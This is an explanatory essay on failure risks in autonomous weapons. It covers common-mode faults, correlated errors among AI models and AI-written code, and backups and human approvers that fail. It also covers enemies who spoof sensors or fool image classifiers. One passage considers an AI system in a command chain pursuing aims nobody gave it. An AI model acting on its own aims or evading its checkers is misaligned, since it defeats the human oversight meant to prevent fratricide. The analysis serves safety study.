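Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding these reviews are. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023, an official said the process had started but would not give details because they were classified.

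The Pentagon has reduced the staff who check its tests. The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves their plans and reports independently on the results. In December 2024, DOT&E issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that much of its work duplicated what others were doing.

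The cuts did not change the directive's requirements, and the Congressional Research Service still listed the test director in the working group ten months later. But the office has fewer people to examine test plans while the Pentagon is buying many more autonomous weapons. Removing real duplication would do no harm, but the services have an interest in getting their weapons approved, and someone outside a weapons programme is more likely to ask whether the test range resembled a war. The effect on individual weapons is difficult to judge because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

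The rules are also being revised. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for updating the directive, and the 2023 text applies until it is replaced. CSIS notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision schedule before, and having one could help it keep up with the technology. The memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after it appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire if the update shortened testing. Gallego (2026) warned that an accident on an ally's territory could cause American forces to lose their bases there, and asked for an answer within two weeks.

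## How identical weapons can all fail at once

A tester who knows how often one weapon fails still doesn't know how many will fail on the same day, because one shared cause can disable a whole fleet. This is called a common-mode failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had at least two emergency diesel generators for each of its six reactors. When an earthquake cut off outside power in March 2011, the generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of them or the electrical equipment they depended on. Only one, an air-cooled generator at the sixth reactor, kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

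Many engineers call this kind of failure common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a Norwegian university course, divide the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is whatever breaks the equipment, such as seawater. The coupling factor is the property that exposes several items to it, such as standing in the same low building. They distinguish common-cause failure from a cascade, in which one failed part brings down the next. Common-cause failure therefore doesn't require tight coupling in Perrow's sense. Drones that never exchange a message can still fail at the same moment if they run the same faulty program.

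### A thousand drones

Suppose a commander sends out 1,000 identical drones, and each has a 0.1 percent chance per mission of a dangerous fault, such as labelling friendly vehicles hostile. If the faults are independent, one drone fails per mission on average. No drone fails on about 37 percent of missions, exactly one fails on another 37 percent, and ten or more fail only about once in nine million missions. If the drones share a single fault instead, the average is still one failure per mission, but none fails on 999 missions out of 1,000 and all 1,000 fail on the other one.

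The shared fault is also harder to find in tests. If the whole fleet flies 100 test missions, independent faults will show up about 100 times, but there is a 90 percent chance that the shared fault won't show up. For the shared fault, the missions count as only 100 independent trials, and 100 clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of 3 percent. A tester who counts the 100,000 clean flights as separate trials will conclude that the rate is below 0.003 percent, when it is really 0.1 percent.

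Real fleets fall between these extremes. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, describes them with one number, β, the fraction of a unit's failures that have a shared cause. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every unit, so a unit that fails with probability *p* fails alone with probability (1 − β)*p* and together with all the others with probability β*p*.

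| Shared fraction of failures (β) | Average failures per mission | How often all 1,000 drones fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Practically never |
| 1% | 1 | Once in 100,000 missions |
| 10% | 1 | Once in 10,000 missions |
| 100% | 1 | Once in 1,000 missions |

The model also shows how little protection an identical backup may add. If a drone carries two identical computers, both fail with probability ((1 − β)*p*)² + β*p*. With *p* at one in 1,000, the probability is one in a million if the failures are independent, but about one in 10,000 if a tenth of them are shared (β = 0.1). A third identical computer would hardly help, because a shared failure would disable it too.

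A checklist in an international safety standard gives β values of 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for equipment such as valves, and 0.5 to 5 percent for controllers. These values may be far too low for copies of one program, which make the same mistake whenever they get the same input. Copies fail separately only if they meet different conditions. The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, for example, grew from each battery's last restart, so batteries restarted at different times would have lost their targets at different times. The F-22s failed together because they crossed the date line together. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted the model to software by grouping redundant components according to what could make them fail at once.

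Long experience can reduce shared failures. In *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that recorded common-cause events at American nuclear plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. But these figures come from decades of records on pumps, valves and generators, and drone software that changes every month will have no such history. Their estimates also suggest that parts are two to three times as likely as usual to fail together when the cause is environmental, such as heat or debris. Weapons that all fly through the same dust or smoke may face a similar risk.

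### What a fleet has in common

A fleet of weapons can share much more than a program.

| Shared element | Possible fault | Weapons that could fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Wrong handling of a date | All that run that version on that date |
| Trained model | Mistakes one kind of ambulance for an army truck | All that use the model and see such an ambulance |
| Training data | No pictures of an ally's new vehicle | All whose models learned from those pictures, even if different companies built them |
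| Updates | A damaged file | All that install it before someone withdraws it |
| Maps | A missing hospital | All that search that area |
| Timing signals | A wrong satellite clock | All that rely on it for navigation |
| Command node | A boundary drawn in the wrong place | All that take orders from that node |

Weapons bought from several companies can still share points of failure. Two drones from different makers may look different but use the same map and timing signal, or models trained on the same photographs.

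### Mass fratricide

Scharre's most alarming scenario is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack their own side. Since identical weapons probably have identical flaws, he argues that armed forces must consider how much damage all the weapons of one type in use at the same time could do together. In the earlier example, a faulty launcher that nobody could stop fired 16 wrong shots, so 60 launchers with the same fault could fire 960.

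He imagines the Patriots of 2003 operating with nobody able to watch or stop them. The combination of conditions that destroyed the F/A-18 was so rare that it probably wouldn't have happened again, but the conditions behind the Tornado's loss could have recurred many times. The real shootdowns were tragic and didn't change the course of the war, but fully autonomous Patriots might have killed far more people.

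Scharre contrasts this with human error. People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make the same mistake. Some evidence for this comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of three AI models on 568 questions. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters.

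Soldiers, however, train to act alike, so they can share flaws too, as the Patriot crews did when they were trained to fire early. The damage stayed small in 2003 partly because commanders could change the procedure after the first loss, which would have helped even if every crew had thought the same way.

The scenario also requires a trigger that activates the fault in many weapons at once, while friendly forces are in range of most of them. Drones spread along a front encounter different vehicles in different light, so a flaw in image recognition would probably cause scattered mistakes. An update, a particular date or a false timing signal is more dangerous because it can affect the whole force within minutes.

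### Separate programmers, same mistakes

One old remedy is to have separately written versions of a program vote, which works best if they fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using a simplified anti-missile system. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that determined from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

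Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. Eight programs failed together in two cases.

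Some of the shared mistakes were simple. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Students at both universities made the same errors, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

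Knight and Leveson were careful not to overstate what their experiment proved. The programs were short, all solved the same problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Voting among programs might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicted. Some advocates of the method attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing it.

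In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million cases that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. Most faulty programs got the same two of the 15 launch conditions wrong. Many agents computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in different programming languages.

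Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the highest number from 10,469 to 419. It removed most of the unusual mistakes but couldn't correct one that two members of a group shared. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Groups of programs from a single AI model gained even less.

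### Errors that AI models share

AI models also share errors when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. A military that buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

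A majority vote can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. Some of the shared errors must come from the questions themselves, since an attractive wrong answer would mislead many people too. The military equivalent is a civilian truck that looks like a missile launcher, and using varied software may not prevent that mistake.

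Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the probability is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

In one set of tests, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. The models made so many errors that their accuracy mattered at least as much as the correlation.

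The balance changes when errors are rare. Suppose a drone fires only if two image classifiers both label a vehicle hostile, and each mislabels 1 percent of friendly vehicles.

| Correlation between errors | Friendly vehicles that both classifiers label hostile |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.26 | 0.27% |
| 0.36 | 0.37% |

Choosing classifiers from different families would prevent more than a quarter of these errors. But the drone would still make 27 times as many as it would if the classifiers failed independently. The correlations come from language models judging written claims, so the figures for drone cameras could be higher or lower.

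### One node above many weapons

Torges, writing for the research organization Forethought, sees a similar danger in the chain of command. In a human army, each level turns a broad order into narrower ones. Subordinates can question an order that makes no sense on the ground, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Replacing them with machines that always obey removes this protection.

Automation first replaces people at the bottom of the chain of command, when one pilot directs several drones. It moves up a level when a lead drone receives a broad task, such as suppressing the air defences in one sector, and divides the work among the others. If people remain only at the top, a single bad order can pass through the entire force without resistance. That order could come from an outside attacker, from an insider staging a coup, or from an AI system that makes a catastrophic mistake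 or pursues aims nobody gave it. Torges stresses that the risk rises well before that point, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force.

He proposes three kinds of safeguard, taken from nuclear command. None fully protects against a software fault that the whole force shares.

| Safeguard | How it works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity of command | Codes and protected links ensure that weapons obey only genuine orders | A genuine order rests on a false target |
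| Containment | Each node can reach only part of the force, and the nodes don't all have the same weakness | Nodes that seem different have the same hidden fault |
| Soundness of command | More than one party must agree to commit the force, or subordinates can refuse on narrow grounds such as legality | Everyone who must agree sees the same wrong picture |

Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their control, and to resist the third, which limits it. This seems right, and it is a serious problem because the person it would restrain is usually the one who would have to accept it. He may overrate human subordinates, though. Arkhipov and Petrov used their own judgement, but the interceptor pilots at Volk Field obeyed a faulty alarm.

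### What the remedies cost

Varied software makes the worst case smaller. Suppose the 1,000 drones run ten different programs, with 100 drones on each, and each program has its own 0.1 percent chance of a fault that affects all its drones. One group of 100 will fail about once in 100 missions, but two or more groups will fail together only about once in 22,000. An average of one drone per mission still fails. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that the programs would share some faults, so the real benefit would be smaller.

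Ten programs also need ten sets of tests. Three million encounters without a failure can rule out a failure rate above one in a million for a single program. If those encounters are divided among ten programs, they can rule out only rates above one in 100,000 for each. AI has made extra versions easy to write, but a force still has to test them, maintain them and train people to use them. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid varied equipment because it adds complexity and leads to maintenance errors.

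*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) recommends building each AI system from several different models, so that one model's critical error is less likely to decide the outcome. This could make each drone more reliable, but if all the drones carry the same set of models, the whole fleet still shares any failures that remain.

Staggering software updates is a cheaper way to keep identical systems from all failing at once. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. The crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines by hand. The company had sent the file to all its customers at once, and later began releasing such files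 in stages. If it had started with 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, the damage would probably have been about a hundredth as large.

A staged release catches only faults that appear quickly. It would have missed the F-22's error unless one of the first aircraft to get the software had crossed the date line. Staging also leaves some weapons with a known flaw for longer. At Dhahran, the correction arrived a day too late even without deliberate delay. An enemy who finds the flaw can use it against the weapons still waiting for the update.

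Limiting how many drones one node controls reduces the damage that node's errors can do. If each of ten nodes can commit no more than 100 drones from a fleet of 1,000, one wrong order endangers at most a tenth of the fleet. But an attack with 500 drones then needs five nodes to cooperate, which takes time and gives the enemy more links to jam. The limit also offers little protection if all ten nodes run the same software and receive the same false track.

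Few armed forces will pay for variety in every function. Knight and Leveson expected most projects to duplicate only their most critical functions, and for a drone the strongest candidate is the stop mechanism. Scharre points out that one fault could both cause wrong attacks and prevent operators from regaining control. A ship's crew can disable a weapon on board by hand, but nobody can reach a drone in the air, so its stop mechanism should not depend on the software it may have to stop.

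## How added backups can make accidents more likely

A separate stop mechanism is a backup, and backups are meant to make total failure less likely. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who imagines a car with two independent brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in 100. With a third circuit, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

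*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of aviation regulation, gives the example of two independent parts that each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period. The chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers use this arithmetic to prove levels of reliability that they could never test.

The calculation can mislead people. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash, and the crew could restart them only after descending out of the cloud. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

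### More guards, less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan's 2004 article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* gave three reasons why more guards could make the sites less secure.

An added part can disable the parts it is meant to back up. Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical aircraft that has very unreliable engines. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Otherwise, the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With two engines, it is lost on 2.8 percent of flights. With four, it almost never loses all power, but there are more engines that can explode, so losses rise to 3.9 percent. Boeing used the same reasoning when it gave the 777 two engines, though those engines were far more reliable.

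An added guard can likewise make theft more likely if he works for the thieves. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That is a good reason to vet guards, but it doesn't show that sites would be safer with fewer of them, because thefts that guards deterred can't appear in the database.

People also make less effort when they know others are doing the same job. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though a smaller group might have missed the error too.

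Finally, people may offset a safety improvement by taking more risk. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger. Two rubber O-rings sealed a critical joint in its booster rocket, the second as a backup for the first. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold would stop the first ring from sealing. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster initially supported a delay. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings.

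Others blame pressure to launch or a NASA culture that had come to accept known hazards. Sagan's explanation is fairly persuasive because the managers changed their position after hearing about the backup. But they may also have wanted a reason to give NASA the answer it hoped for.

### How much do people relax?

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's results depend heavily on numbers nobody has measured. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried a proportional reduction instead. The table gives the chance that at least one guard does the job, if their failures are otherwise independent.

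| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, six guards achieve nothing, which is hard to believe. Bunn added that a larger force can have advantages Sagan left out. It has enough people for a two-person rule, and its members are less likely to run from a fight they expect to lose. He recommended measuring the effect of guard numbers in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold.

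Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, infiltrators among the guards made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltrator problem worse. Riskier operation did not backfire by itself. The simulation starts from Sagan's assumptions, so it clarifies his argument more than it tests it.

### Safety devices that cause accidents

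Perrow objects to backups because a safety device is one more part, and it can interact with the others in ways its designers didn't expect. Dulac and colleagues recount that in 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Perrow writes that one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

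Backups can also hide faults. In 1995 American regulators criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main slide and a reserve. The reserve slide could fail unnoticed, and the aircraft might then fly for a long time one failure away from disaster.

A backup also needs a device to detect the failure and switch to it. When an airliner's engine fails, an electronic supervisor cuts the fuel, adjusts the rudder and compensates for the lost thrust. If designers duplicated that supervisor, they would need another device to choose between the two copies, and so on. At some point they have to rely on a single part that has no backup.

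### Two sensors and two kinds of error

Brakes are an easy case for backups because the main danger is that they won't work. A weapon can also fire when it shouldn't, so a second sensor can either catch attackers the first one misses or check for false alarms, depending on how designers connect it.

Suppose each sensor misses 10 percent of hostile tracks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of friendly tracks. As before, there are 10 hostile and 10,000 friendly tracks. The last column assumes that a tenth of each sensor's false alarms come from a cause that affects every sensor at once.

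| Rule for firing | Attackers missed | Expected fratricides, independent sensors | Expected fratricides, a tenth of false alarms shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Either of two | 1% | 20 | 19 |
| Both of two | 19% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.03 | 1 |

A system that fires when either of two sensors raises an alarm misses a tenth as many hostile targets as a system with one sensor, but it causes twice as many fratricides. Requiring both alarms almost eliminates fratricide but nearly doubles the misses. A force that adds a sensor without deciding which error it most wants to prevent may therefore make that error more common.

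Three sensors with a majority vote do better than a single sensor in both respects, which is the best argument for redundancy in weapons. But as with identical backup computers, even a few shared faults make the result much worse than simple multiplication would suggest, as the last column shows.

### A person as the second check

A human approver works like a second sensor in a system that attacks only when both sensors identify a target. If the software alone would attack 10 friendly tracks and the approver refuses nine in ten wrong targets, one friendly track is still attacked. If the approver also refuses one in ten real attackers, the share of attackers missed rises from 10 to 19 percent.

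Now suppose the commander, reassured by the approver, loosens the software so that it selects 1 percent of friendly tracks. The approver receives 100 wrong targets and approves 10, as many as the software would have attacked alone at the old setting. If the longer queue makes the approver hurry and reject only half, there will be 50 fratricides. The looser setting finds more attackers, but the approver no longer makes friendly aircraft any safer.

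Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people check less carefully when they share the job. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), volunteers monitored an automated process while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring and expected feedback only on the team's result each found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, so two people together did no better than one. When the volunteers expected individual feedback, this drop disappeared and pairs did better than people working alone.

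*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from a task modelled on breast cancer screening. Volunteers searched blurred images for rare letter Es, either alone or as one of two inspectors who couldn't see each other's findings. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while pairs found 71 percent, slightly more than the 65 percent expected from two independent searchers. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, as expected when an alarm from either inspector is enough to trigger a response.

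In a second experiment, the later inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the earlier one. Later inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for earlier inspectors, but their time was not significantly shorter than that of people working alone. In the final part, the marks stopped appearing although there were still targets to find. Pairs found 67 percent of these targets, and people working alone found 36 percent.

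A robot can have a similar effect to a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected circuit boards, some alone and others after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five of the 96 defects. Students working after it found 3.3 of those five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups searched nearly all of every board, so the students working after the robot seem to have looked at defects without noticing them.

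Even so, the weaker check was worth having. Together, the robot and a student missed fewer than two of the 96 defects. A student alone would miss about 15 if they found 84 percent of all the defects, the same rate as for those five. A less vigilant second checker can still make the whole system more reliable, provided nobody takes more risks because of the extra check.

A person approving an automated weapon's decisions is probably in a situation closer to the discouraging experiment than to the screening one, because the software is usually right, the approver sees its answer first, and the approver may have other work to do at the same time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who oversee AI agents described checking less after repeated success and under time pressure. One had asked an agent to write some software, looked at a few functions and carried on without reading the rest. Laboratory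 volunteers and office workers have less at stake than soldiers do, but Patriot crews in 2003 also trusted their software too readily.

### A second model or a second battery

A second AI model doesn't get bored, and Gorbett and colleagues say that using one model to check another is now standard practice. But the checker may make the same mistakes as the model it checks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. If two image classifiers share errors that often, the second one's agreement that a bus is a missile launcher adds little evidence.

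Gorbett and colleagues also tested probes as checkers. These are small programs that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. With probes, the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell from 13.3 to 9.1 percent. The probes' errors overlapped at least as much as errors in the models' answers, so the drop came from the probes' greater accuracy. A more accurate checker is therefore useful even if it isn't independent. A checker that uses different evidence, such as an aircraft's flight path instead of its image, is more likely to make different mistakes.

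Overlapping air-defence batteries are usually a backup against missed attackers. Three batteries that each stop 90 percent of attackers would together stop 99.9 percent, if they failed independently. But if each can fire without the others' agreement, all three must identify every friendly aircraft correctly. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent each, about 30 of 10,000 friendly tracks would trigger at least one battery. The extra radars can also create errors that a single battery wouldn't make, as probably happened with the Patriots' ghost tracks in 2003.

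A headquarters can assign each target to one battery, which avoids wasting missiles and lowers the risk of firing on friendly aircraft. The other crews may then stop watching that target closely. If the assigned battery fails, they have seconds to find out and take over, so the arrangement depends on the communications link used to alert them.

### Why backups work on airliners

Airliners are the strongest counterexample to pessimism about redundancy. They depend on it in almost every critical system, and fatal accidents now occur on fewer than one in a million flights. Well-trained crews and thorough accident investigations also contribute to this record. Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove the hazard. But nobody can remove the hazard of an engine stopping in flight, and a second engine clearly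 reduces the danger when one does.

Redundancy helps in aircraft because designers do much more than add parts. It is likely to be useful under the conditions below, which are harder to meet in a weapons network.

| Condition | On an airliner | In a weapons network |
|---|---|---|
| Backups fail for different reasons | Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite | Different sensors may all see the same misleading vehicle |
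| One failure can't spread to the rest | Engines sit apart, in casings built to contain broken blades | A shared picture carries a false track to every battery |
| Someone finds out when a backup is dead | Mechanics can inspect and test idle parts | Peacetime offers no real attackers to test against |
| Checkers work separately and answer for their own results | Different mechanics can service each engine | Approvers see the software's label before they decide |
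| Nobody uses the added safety to take more risk | Regulators limit how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport | Commanders under attack have good reason to loosen the settings |

Airlines don't always meet these conditions either. On one three-engine Lockheed airliner, the same maintenance staff left the O-rings out of the oil lines on all three engines, and several of the engines failed in flight. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 exploded and disabled all three hydraulic systems, a combined failure the industry had thought impossible.

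Armed forces could measure whether the people who approve targets are paying attention. Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into some X-ray images, which keeps screeners alert because they see threats more often. A weapons network could add fake friendly aircraft, wrongly labelled hostile, to an approver's queue and record how many the approver refuses. In 1979, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live display, so engineers would have to make sure that no fake target could reach a launcher.

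## What changes when an enemy is trying to cause the failure

Perrow built his theory mostly on plants, ships and aircraft whose operators, however careless, wanted them to run safely. Military systems also face enemies who try to make them fail. An engineer might put fake targets in a crew's queue to keep the crew alert, but an enemy does it to make the crew waste missiles or fire on its own side. Scharre called this danger "adversarial risk" and gave it a chapter of his 2016 study, because armed forces, unlike power companies, exist to face an opponent.

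### What an opponent adds

Some of the added risk comes from missing information and haste. A puzzled operator at a power plant can phone a colleague and believe the answer. During the Soviet false alarm of 1983, officers in Moscow could have phoned Washington, but they could not have trusted a denial, since a real attacker would also have denied it. Each side in a war tries to act before the other, leaving less time to check. Missing information makes a system more complex in Perrow's sense, and haste tightens its coupling. An enemy can therefore move a network towards the dangerous corner of his chart without touching its computers.

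An enemy can also interfere directly by jamming a link, feeding a system false data (spoofing), or hacking into its computers. Scharre adds "behavioral hacking", in which an enemy exploits a machine's predictable behaviour without breaking into it. For example, if a battery fires at every track of a certain kind, an enemy can send cheap drones that produce such tracks until the battery runs out of missiles.

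Scharre argues that people resist such tricks better because they can ignore an order that makes no sense, such as one to attack their own base. His example is weaker than it looks because a programmer can easily add a rule against attacking listed bases, though such a rule covers only the tricks somebody anticipated.

Image recognition can be deceived, and the evidence for this is old but clear. Scharre describes an experiment in which neural networks labelled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other objects with over 99.6 percent confidence, although the same networks usually recognized objects about as well as people do. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe a person who fooled a classifier by wearing a picture. They warn that adapting a public model for military use is risky because the adaptation changes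 only a small part of it. An enemy can study the public version, and its weaknesses may carry over to the weapon. These experiments prove that the weaknesses exist, but not how often an enemy could use them in battle, where distance, dust and movement also affect the image.

Deception of navigation systems now happens outside the laboratory. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah, and maritime analysts suspected interference with its satellite navigation.

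### From chance to discovery

Suppose a dangerous state arises by chance in one of every ten million encounters and always leads to a wrong shot. Over the 2.5 million notional encounters in the Patriot example, it would cause 0.25 wrong shots on average. If an enemy learns how to produce the state, its natural rarity no longer offers any protection. The risk therefore depends on how likely the enemy is to discover the state and how often the enemy can use it before someone corrects the fault.

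The expected number of wrong shots is *Np* + *qk*, where *N* is the number of encounters, *p* is the chance that the state arises in each one, *q* is the chance that the enemy discovers it, and *k* is the number of times the enemy uses it before it is corrected. The table uses invented values of 5 percent for *q* and 20 for *k*.

| Chance of the state per encounter | Wrong shots by chance | Wrong shots provoked | Total |
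|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.025 | 1 | 1.025 |

Making the state that triggers a fault a hundred times rarer prevents nearly all chance failures, but none of those an enemy causes by creating that state. To reduce enemy-caused failures, a force has to make the fault harder to find, notice sooner when an enemy is using it, or remove it.

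Clues also make a rare fault easier to find. If a fault needs one particular combination of ten settings, each with four possible values, a random tester takes about a million tries to find it. A searcher who can tell when each setting is right needs at most 40, because they can test the settings one at a time. A weapon that reveals little about its internal state gives an enemy fewer clues.

An enemy can produce a dangerous state at will only if it controls every condition that state requires. In the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, an enemy might have created the false track, but not the automatic mode or the order to make the battery ready. If a state requires both an echo that occurs once in 10,000 encounters and a battery setting that occurs once in 1,000, it arises by chance once in 10 million encounters. An enemy who can fake only the echo still raises the risk to one in 1,000 per attempt,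 which is 10,000 times the natural rate.

Even a rich military would struggle to find its own faults before an enemy does. Anderson (2020), in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, shows why with a simple model. A large program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. A small team of attackers tests for 10,000 hours a year and finds 10 bugs. The defender tests for 100 million hours a year and finds about 100,000. That is a tenth of the total, so the defender has a 10 percent chance of having found any particular bug the attackers know, and about a one in ten billion chance of having found all ten. For an even chance of finding all ten, the defender would need about 2.7 billion hours of testing, or 27 years at the same rate.

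Anderson's result depends on the bugs being separate and very numerous. His earlier paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, which has a version of the same example, points out that one improved tool might remove half the dangerous bugs at once, and that designers could make the critical part of a system small enough to check completely.

Cheap automated testing could also shift the advantage to the defender. If both sides had 100 times as many testing hours, the attacker would find about 1,000 bugs, but the defender would miss only about 45 of the million. The attacker would have less than a 5 percent chance of knowing any of those 45. This works only if the defender repairs everything it finds and adds no new bugs, which is unlikely for drone software that changes every month.

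Who does the testing also matters. Anderson thinks that reviews by people who want a system to pass are essentially useless compared with the work of people seriously trying to break it. For nuclear command and control, Sandia and the National Security Agency competed to find bugs in each other's designs. A similar contest would suit autonomous weapons, since tests without an enemy cover only natural conditions.

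An enemy also chooses when to exploit the faults it finds. Safety engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the likelihood of a failure by its consequences, as if the two were independent. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, explain that this fails for attacks, because a more damaging result gives the attacker a stronger motive. An enemy who discovers a fault shared by 1,000 drones has good reason to wait until most of them are in the air near friendly troops, and until then the drones' safety record will look good.

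### Two automated forces that have never met

Opposing systems may also interact dangerously even if neither side is trying to deceive the other's machines. Opposing forces don't share their software, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together. Scharre's civilian example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs helped drive an American share index down by nearly 10 percent in minutes.

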